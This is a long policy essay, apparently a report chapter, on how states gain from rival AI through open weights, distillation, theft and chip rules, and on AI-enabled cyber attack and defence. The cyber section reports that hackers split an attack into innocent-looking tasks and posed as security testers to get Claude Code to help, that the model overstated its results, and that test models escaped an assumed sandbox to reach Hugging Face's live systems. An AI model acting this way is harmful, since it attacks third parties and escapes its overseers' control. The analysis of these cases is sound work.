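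Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a compromise that would require any model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for risks such as cyberattack and bioweapons before anyone could market it in the United States. This requirement would bind a company like Airbnb, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but would do little about a hacker who had already downloaded the weights.

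By late November the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models. The White House's August framework for testing models before release expressly did not restrict open models after release, and officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October the government barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, and China protested (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that would go further but had not become law. A House bill would stop agencies from buying software built on Chinese models, and a section of the Senate's defence bill would cover models that others derive from Chinese ones.

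Even the Entity List might have less effect than its supporters hope. Z.ai is already listed under its former name, Zhipu, and CAISI still downloaded the company's GLM-5.2. Rules on government purchasing may have more effect, because a software company that wants federal customers has a reason to drop Chinese models from all its products. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts expect the DeepSeek ban to spread in this way.

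America's partners could face the same pressure. Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. ORF Middle East expects US agencies to scrutinise countries whose companies adopt Chinese weights on a large scale, as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. The chairmen of the House committees make the same comparison and note that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American networks. They think models would be harder to remove, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

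### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control software that people could copy for almost nothing. Until the 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon, because officials feared that hostile states would use it to keep their messages secret. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the controls failed. Encryption methods spread through academic papers and open-source software, American companies complained about lost business, and the government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000.

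The best-known case involved Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer whose email encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters meanwhile printed the program's code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Netscape obeyed the rules and gave foreigners a version of its web browser with weaker encryption. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message encrypted with that version.

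Published weights are as hard to recall as PGP was, but the two cases differ in three ways. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while K3 needs dozens of scarce chips that a government can track and license. Any good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, and thousands did, but only a handful of organisations can train a model like K3. Finally, a model falls behind within months, whereas good encryption stayed good for years. A government that can't recall the last release may therefore still achieve a lot by preventing the next one.

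### Whether the next model will be open

China's government has so far encouraged open releases. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. The committees see this as a plan to make the world dependent on Chinese models. If they are right, Beijing has a reason to keep encouraging open releases, at least until enough countries are dependent.

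But there are signs that access is tightening. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot published K3 under its own licence, while Z.ai still uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use a model commercially for free. A developer that earns nothing when companies such as Airbnb or DoorDash use its models has a motive to start charging, or to keep its best model closed.

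Safety may become another reason to withhold weights. In August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It tested the model with outside security partners during the delay, then released the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might change its mind about open releases if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The United States can also affect what China has available to publish, because the November rule limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries.

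If Chinese releases stopped, American ones might partly replace them. In October the start-up Reflection AI published Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, and Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. Nvidia's reason to fund such models seems likely to last, because every organisation that runs its own model needs chips. But Beam is much smaller than K3, and a state that chose Chinese weights to avoid depending on the United States would lose that independence by switching to American ones.

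A state that stopped receiving open models would keep everything its copy could already do, but it would fall another month behind every month. If AI's value doubled each year, a user who began four months behind would have about 20 per cent of the leader's level after two years without a new release. The tax office could carry on as before, but a bank defending itself against newer models would be in trouble long before the two years were up. Still, both would have had months to look for another supplier, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access without warning.

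## Copying a rival's model by distillation, theft and reverse engineering

China can't download Fable or GPT, and American suppliers won't serve Chinese companies. American firms and officials say that Chinese laboratories have responded by copying. A copier still has to train its own model, with its own engineers and chips, so it is debatable whether it benefits from a rival's AI "without developing it". But it does save part of what the first developer spent on finding out what works.

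Distillation also suits some states better than others. American suppliers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they buy, so an ally that distilled Claude would risk losing its access. A Chinese laboratory doesn't face this risk because it has no legitimate access. A middle power that only wants a cheap specialised model can avoid the risk by distilling an open-weight model whose licence allows it.

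### How distillation works

Developers routinely distil their own models, using a large one (the teacher) to train a smaller, cheaper one (the student). In the original form of the technique, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A hosted service normally returns only text, so an outsider has to train the student on that text instead.

The outsider writes thousands or millions of prompts that exercise some skill, such as repairing faulty programs, and saves the teacher's replies. It discards bad replies, such as programs that don't run. Then it takes a model it has already pre-trained, the student, and adjusts the weights to make the teacher's replies more likely. For a prompt *x* and a reply with tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*), where *p* is the probability the student gives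 to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a 10 per cent probability adds 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it gave 90 per cent adds only 0.1, so training changes the student most where it differs most from the teacher.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A stronger teacher model can also supply both the tasks and the scores, and the student model may then find solutions the teacher never wrote.

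DeepSeek's own research shows how well distillation can work. In January 2025 it trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. The distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored only 47 per cent.

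Distillation improves a model much less on abilities that the examples don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that they had learned its confident style and little of its factual knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding examples. A copier therefore needs a good model of its own to start with, and it can't learn how to build the next one from its rival's answers.

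A model's detailed reasoning is especially valuable to a copier. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment on programming and defensive security tasks, in which student models trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. This explains why the leading firms now hide most of their models' reasoning.

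### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. It says that together they held over 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
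| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use |

The laboratories reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has published no raw records that an outsider could check. It also has an interest in the matter, because these companies compete with it and it has long lobbied for tighter controls on chips.

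The accusations have grown since. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on such copying. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the companies probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge.

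China's government rejected the charge against Moonshot in July and said that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' questions in November. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models when it published its R1 research in *Nature* in 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by those models. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that DeepSeek's V3 model often introduced itself as ChatGPT, which those web pages could also explain.

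### How much the copied answers helped

The three agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development and say it made the work much faster and cheaper, but they give no figures for the time or money saved. Their evidence is also clearly flawed, because the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Neither model was out by mid-2025, and DeepSeek had first released R1 in January 2025.

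The volume of data better indicates what copying could have achieved. If an average exchange came to 2,000 tokens, 16.5 million exchanges would yield 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 450 times as many. Copied answers on that scale can't replace pre-training, but they are more than enough for post-training, where 800,000 examples greatly improved the Qwen model. By that standard, Moonshot and MiniMax had plenty. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look modest, though it may have had other sources.

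MiniMax's behaviour suggests that it found the data useful. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers replied that he had offered no evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Before K3 came out, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only three days in June and about two weeks in July. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes weeks or months, so Fable 5's answers could hardly have shaped more than the last stage of refinement. Older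 Claude models, however, had been available for much longer.

The newest evidence on how much copying helps comes from Z.ai, which planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, copied data had been saving Z.ai at least some weeks. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says lets a model with 750 billion parameters perform like one with two or three trillion. Z.ai seems to be both copying heavily and doing good research.

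### o1 and R1

A follower can learn a great deal from a rival's model without copying its answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which worked through intermediate steps before answering and did better the longer it worked. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and said little about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as o1.

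Law professors Arbel and Tokson consider the release of o1 the most significant example of how AI knowledge spreads. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more computing power when it answers would help, but they didn't know whether this would work on a large scale. The release showed that it did, so other laboratories could move their people and chips to an approach they knew would work.

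DeepSeek's published method supports this reading. DeepSeek gave its model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, let it try each problem many times, and rewarded the successful attempts. An early version, R1-Zero, was given no worked examples of reasoning at this stage, yet its score on the same high-school competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models, but Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that OpenAI published no evidence.

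Four months is not a reliable measure of how long it takes to catch up this way. DeepSeek had already previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, only two months after o1, so it had probably begun work before o1 came out. As Goldstein and Salib observe, OpenAI had also announced a much stronger model, o3, a few weeks before R1 appeared.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who obtained a model's weights would have the model itself and would not need to train one. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who leads a Georgetown University team that studies AI and cybersecurity, told a US congressional commission in April that American AI companies are tempting targets. Many are young firms with little experience of serious espionage, and their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

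He thinks China's motives have been mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services in China and has discouraged companies from buying American chips. It also has reason to fear that a foreign model, even a stolen one, carries its maker's views or a hidden trigger. But models such as Mythos are now good enough at hacking to be worth stealing, and a state that can't rent one may have to steal it to learn what it can do. The companies that make these models also hold long lists of unrepaired software flaws.

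Lohn describes the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips and efforts to recruit or coerce researchers, but cites no theft of a frontier model's weights. Arbel and Tokson mention one known breach of a major AI company, in which intruders took proprietary data, and suspect that others have gone unnoticed. A stolen model would be a single snapshot, with the same limits as downloaded weights.

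### Whether AI leaks faster than weapons do

Arbel and Tokson argue from these cases that AI knowledge is "leaky", so a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors speed up too. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and a much smaller laboratory, OpenAI, used it to overtake Google. Leaders can also learn from their competitors, as when Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

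The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reached nearly the opposite conclusion about weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), arguing that modern weapons are much harder to copy than older ones. An older theory holds that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy an invention without paying for the research, and Gilli and Gilli accept that this was once roughly true. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service within about four years. But a modern fighter aircraft has a vast number of parts that must work together under extreme conditions, and much of the knowledge needed to build one exists only in the habits of experienced teams. Although Chinese hackers stole data on American fighters, China struggled for years to build a suitable engine for its J-20 stealth fighter.

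Gaps in such fields can last for decades. The United States had a stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. In extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, ASML still has no commercial rival. Lohn explains that stolen designs would not be enough to build such a machine, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience. Arbel and Tokson accept both examples but answer that those leads rest on factories, capital and tacit skill, whereas AI advances spread through papers, online access and researchers who change jobs.

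A hosted model that is on sale is easier to copy than a weapon such as the F-22, because anyone with an account can question it a few million times and learn much of what a copier wants to know. But the supplier controls access, and American firms give their most dangerous models only to vetted users. Laboratories without access can't distil those models, so the abilities with the most military value may leak most slowly.

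Tacit knowledge gives the leader somewhat less protection in AI than in jet engines. Running tens of thousands of chips together for months takes experience, but several Chinese companies already have it. Lohn adds that businesses everywhere are writing down their know-how so that AI agents can use it, which could let future thieves steal knowledge that blueprints leave out.

The case for quick imitation is weakest for hardware. Training and running a large model takes advanced chips, and making those chips depends on lithography, which has long been hard to copy. Even Arbel and Tokson expect any lasting American lead to come from chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity. Their argument applies to models and Gilli and Gilli's applies to hardware, and a state copying a rival's AI needs both.

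### The chip rule of 19 November

Anthropic similarly argues for export controls on the grounds that limiting chips also limits copying, since a copier uses chips to train on what it extracts. Chinese laboratories partly escaped this limit by renting American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, says Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

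A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. It regulates the supply of chips, because existing export law doesn't clearly cover renting access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to Chinese firms. The rule also covers computing provided to firms from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, and to the foreign subsidiaries of all these firms.

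The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. The limit would allow about eleven installations of K3 at the minimum size Moonshot recommends, but it is half of what the South Korean consortium used to train its much less ambitious model. The rule therefore hampers training and very large services much more than modest use.

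Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, although lawyers are still working out whom this provision covers. The rule also formally deletes the unused export category for model weights. Washington now relies on controlling chips, but its chip policy has been uneven. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased direct sales of Nvidia's H200 by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. By late April, according to Lohn, the commerce secretary had told senators that China had bought none.

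Moonshot is especially vulnerable because it trains on rented computers abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing access to them entirely could double the time between its major models from six months to a year or more, which would push Kimi K4 to about mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

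A longer interval between releases would also affect every state that runs Moonshot's models. Suppose each new model is four months behind the frontier when it appears. Just before the next release, users are ten months behind if releases are six months apart, and sixteen months behind if they are twelve months apart. If the value of the best AI doubles every year, the value users get at that point falls from 56 to 40 per cent of the leader's.

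### Making models harder to copy

American firms now look for signs of copying, such as hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same prompt. They verify customers more strictly and share warning signs with one another and with cloud companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in July and tried to make models repeat their hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to recover such reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests didn't cover ordinary answers, which remain useful for training.

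After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's, according to Reuters' source. A laboratory can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct copying. Lohn told the commission it was uncertain whether American statutes on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. Senators had introduced a bill on the subject two weeks earlier.

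Some of the defences harm honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The three US agencies go further and recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The signs of copying they list include new accounts that immediately run at maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A foreign ministry that gave all its staff a new model on the same morning could show similar signs, and it could not easily tell that its answers had become worse.

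## Cyber attack and defence when capability spreads

Every route that brings a capable model to a state also brings it to people who might attack that state. They can rent a model under a false name, download published weights, or use a copy that someone else trained on the answers of a rival's model. Researchers have measured this danger best in cyber security. The danger is also hard to separate from the benefit there, because defenders and attackers both start by searching software for flaws, which are mistakes that let an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't intend. A defender who finds a flaw writes a patch to correct it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A model that finds flaws well can help either, and its supplier often can't tell from a single request which one is asking.

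### An espionage campaign on a rented model

The best-documented case is the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how the group got Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to take part. The operators wrote software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to groups of agents. They also told the model that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Each job looked innocent by itself, so the model did work that it would probably have refused if given the whole plan.

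People chose the roughly thirty targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and approved the main steps. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Stealing and sorting a database took the model two to six hours and the person five to twenty minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of the model's work could supervise 24 such jobs at once. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the shortage of skilled people has until now been the main limit on the number of attacks.

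The campaign succeeded against only a handful of its targets. It relied mostly on free tools that security testers use. The model often overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check them. These details all come from Anthropic, which estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and warning the victims. No supplier could have done that if the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers. But hackers need much less from a supplier than government departments do, because a few weeks of disguised access can be enough for a break-in. Suppliers' bans on Chinese customers therefore hinder China's ministries more than its hackers.

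### What the models can do in tests

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on how well publicly available models could carry out a simulated attack on a company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's account of the results, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack over eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65. No model completed the whole attack, and performance dropped sharply when a model had to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned or manage several processes at once. The attacks also tended to be noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

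By July, four publicly released closed models had completed a similar exercise called The Last Ones. The attacker starts inside a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used this exercise to compare K3, the large Chinese open model, with the leading American models. It also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to write an exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

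| Result | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average and had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. On ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent.

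The testers switched off the American suppliers' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore overstates the gap between what a criminal could do with a rented American model and with K3. It better reflects the gap for an organisation that can use the American models without their safeguards, such as the developer itself.

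K3's results are also less certain than the others. Because of how it was hosted, the testers ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to give a precise success rate. A model that succeeds a third of the time would succeed at most once in about a tenth of all sets of ten attempts.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts can also be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. In a real network, however, each noisy failure might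 alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately left open, so finishing it shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside.

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. For most of 2025 it measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills, but by mid-2026 this had shrunk to 4 to 7 months. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter in August. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) summarises the letter as saying that organisations had only months to prepare. K3's July results probably understate what open models can do now, because Z.ai has since published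 GLM-5.3, which it had delayed because of the model's hacking ability.

### Weaker defenders, well-equipped attackers

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state relying on a rival's AI could lose the best models for defence while its attackers keep models that are nearly as good. Every foreign customer lost access to the best models under the US order of June 2026. Nobody can recall published weights, and an order to an American supplier doesn't affect a hostile state that has trained its own model.

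The state may have fewer tools than its attackers even without a cut-off. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September, it said the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A power company outside that group would have to defend itself with weaker tools.

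Woodward and Rogoyski themselves report that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. In the AI-run campaigns seen so far, attackers used unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A government can fix all of these without a frontier model, so for most organisations, losing access to one would do less damage than neglecting ordinary maintenance. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* gave a similar diagnosis in November, warning that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations open to AI that uncovers old weaknesses, and that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

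That evidence describes past attacks, though, and attackers had little reason to look for new flaws while old ones still worked. As AI makes new flaws easier to find, more attackers may use them against organisations that keep their systems up to date. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the exposure as a future risk and expect it to grow as models improve. They worry most about organisations with old systems and small budgets, which will face better-equipped attackers but can't easily adopt AI defences. Small states can suffer badly from such attacks. Costa Rica declared a national emergency over ransomware in 2022, before attackers had today's models.

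Defenders can use open models too. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the model library. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. So a state that loses access to American models would not be defenceless, even against a stronger attacker, though Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most ministries. The attack began as an accident in a developer's laboratory, so it could just as easily have hit an organisation that had refused all foreign AI.

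An American ally mainly has to worry about criminals and hostile states such as China and Russia. If it lost access to American models, it could defend itself with open models like those many of its attackers use, and American agencies would probably still warn it of threats. China has to worry about American agencies, which can get the strongest closed models before anyone else. K3 scored zero out of 41, against an average of 20, which suggests how badly China might do with only open models. A non-aligned state may face attackers from both sides without getting warnings from either.

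### Patches that reach a rival

A state can benefit from another state's AI without using it when the AI finds flaws in software both states run. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a critical one in SQLite, a free database program built into phones, browsers and many other products worldwide. Only attackers knew about the flaw, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and Google's discovery allowed SQLite's maintainers to fix it before anyone exploited it. Chinese and American phone makers that use SQLite could both install the fix without an account with Google.

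Later models search much more widely. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. When a member of Project Glasswing, such as Microsoft or Google, fixes a widely used product, the update also goes to customers who were never allowed to use Mythos. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay on how Washington should use its lead, predicts that China will benefit from such updates.

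But a state gets this benefit only if it runs the same software. Sanctions have led China to develop domestic replacements for Western programs, and Microsoft won't fix the flaws in those. China Books Review suggests that Beijing may come to see home-grown software as a greater weakness than US sanctions. It adds that Chinese platforms built to meet the government's surveillance demands are unusually easy to attack. Replacing Western software protects China from being cut off, but it could also leave the country with more flaws to find by itself.

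A patch can also increase the risk to users who are slow to install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch corrected, and attack anyone still using the old version. AI speeds up that comparison. Flaws must also be fixed once they are found. In a two-year contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, the finalists' AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software but supplied only 11 patches for such flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI now finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A state with few engineers would fall behind first, even if every patch were free.

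China Books Review proposes giving China a little more help in exchange for restraint. The United States would let an agreed set of important Chinese companies have Mythos test their software. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much the model could do, and allied institutions would face fewer restrictions. China would get some of the model's defensive value without getting a tool for attack. But the companies would have to show an American firm their code and its flaws, and Beijing would have good reason to fear that American intelligence would see them too. Britain could accept such an arrangement much more easily.

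### The encryption findings of December 2026

Whoever finds a security flaw can tell some people before others. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography lets two computers exchange messages that outsiders can't read, and it relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to take too long to solve. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, that they had promptly reported them to the US government, and that the public faced no immediate threat. They withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates.

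Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack on a proposed method for digital signatures and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought it was an ideal time for AI to get good at public code-breaking. The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist future quantum computers, and attacks on the new methods would show which ones deserve trust. Every state that uses the methods would benefit, but only if researchers publish what they find.

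Before any public warning about the December findings, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays these reports from the New York Times and the Financial Times. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied them by 4 December. The NSA had also been using AI for months to examine cryptographic standards and had kept the results secret.

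On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Some American companies already knew more than the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying his company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

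Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies, not criminals. Britain kept its target of moving its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. A government without a classified briefing cannot tell which timetable fits the danger.

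A state without its own advanced AI can still protect itself, because the US post-quantum standards are public and the weaknesses don't affect them. Many people will get these standards through automatic updates, and Whitehouse said that they already protect about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. *NCSC's Cryptographic agility (2026)* gives general advice on keeping pace with faster changes in cryptography. Even an adversary can adopt the American standards, so the fix spreads much more widely than knowledge of the weaknesses.

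But new encryption can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later, and American agencies can do the same to other countries. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Axios report that the companies told the agency they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. If they are right, the US government may have gained a way to read old foreign messages as well as time to protect its own. No public evidence shows that the government has used the findings this way, and the companies say they have restricted access to them.

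Washington therefore gained most, a few American companies and Britain got early or confidential information, and everyone else had to wait for a warning without details. That is tolerable for a middle power with a well-run migration plan, but much worse for a rival, whose diplomatic and military messages American agencies most want to read. China can ask its own researchers to look for the weaknesses, and they know from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside America are also doing research. If China had stopped developing advanced models, it would have had to rely on conventional research or on its rival's willingness to disclose.

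### Whether biology follows the same pattern

Biological knowledge is also dual-use, since a model that helps a scientist design a vaccine might help someone else make a dangerous virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If such a model's weights were public, anyone could remove the safeguards. The lag measured in hacking skills can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so the danger should spread more slowly than it does with software. Defence is slower too, because a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, while a software patch can reach a billion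 devices overnight. The countries that make the vaccine may also serve themselves first. Rivals have a stronger reason to cooperate on biological threats than on cyber attacks, because a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. China Books Review suggests that the United States and China build on their agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons by applying the same principle to biological threats that AI accelerates.

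## Military use of another state's AI

War is the hardest test of the claim that states can safely benefit from a rival's advanced AI without developing it, because armies most need their tools when other states have the most reason to withhold or destroy them. Armed forces seldom reveal how they use AI or how well it works, so there is little public evidence. The best-documented cases are a military chatbot that Chinese researchers built on an American model and American forces' use of an American model in a war.

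### ChatBIT and DeepSeek

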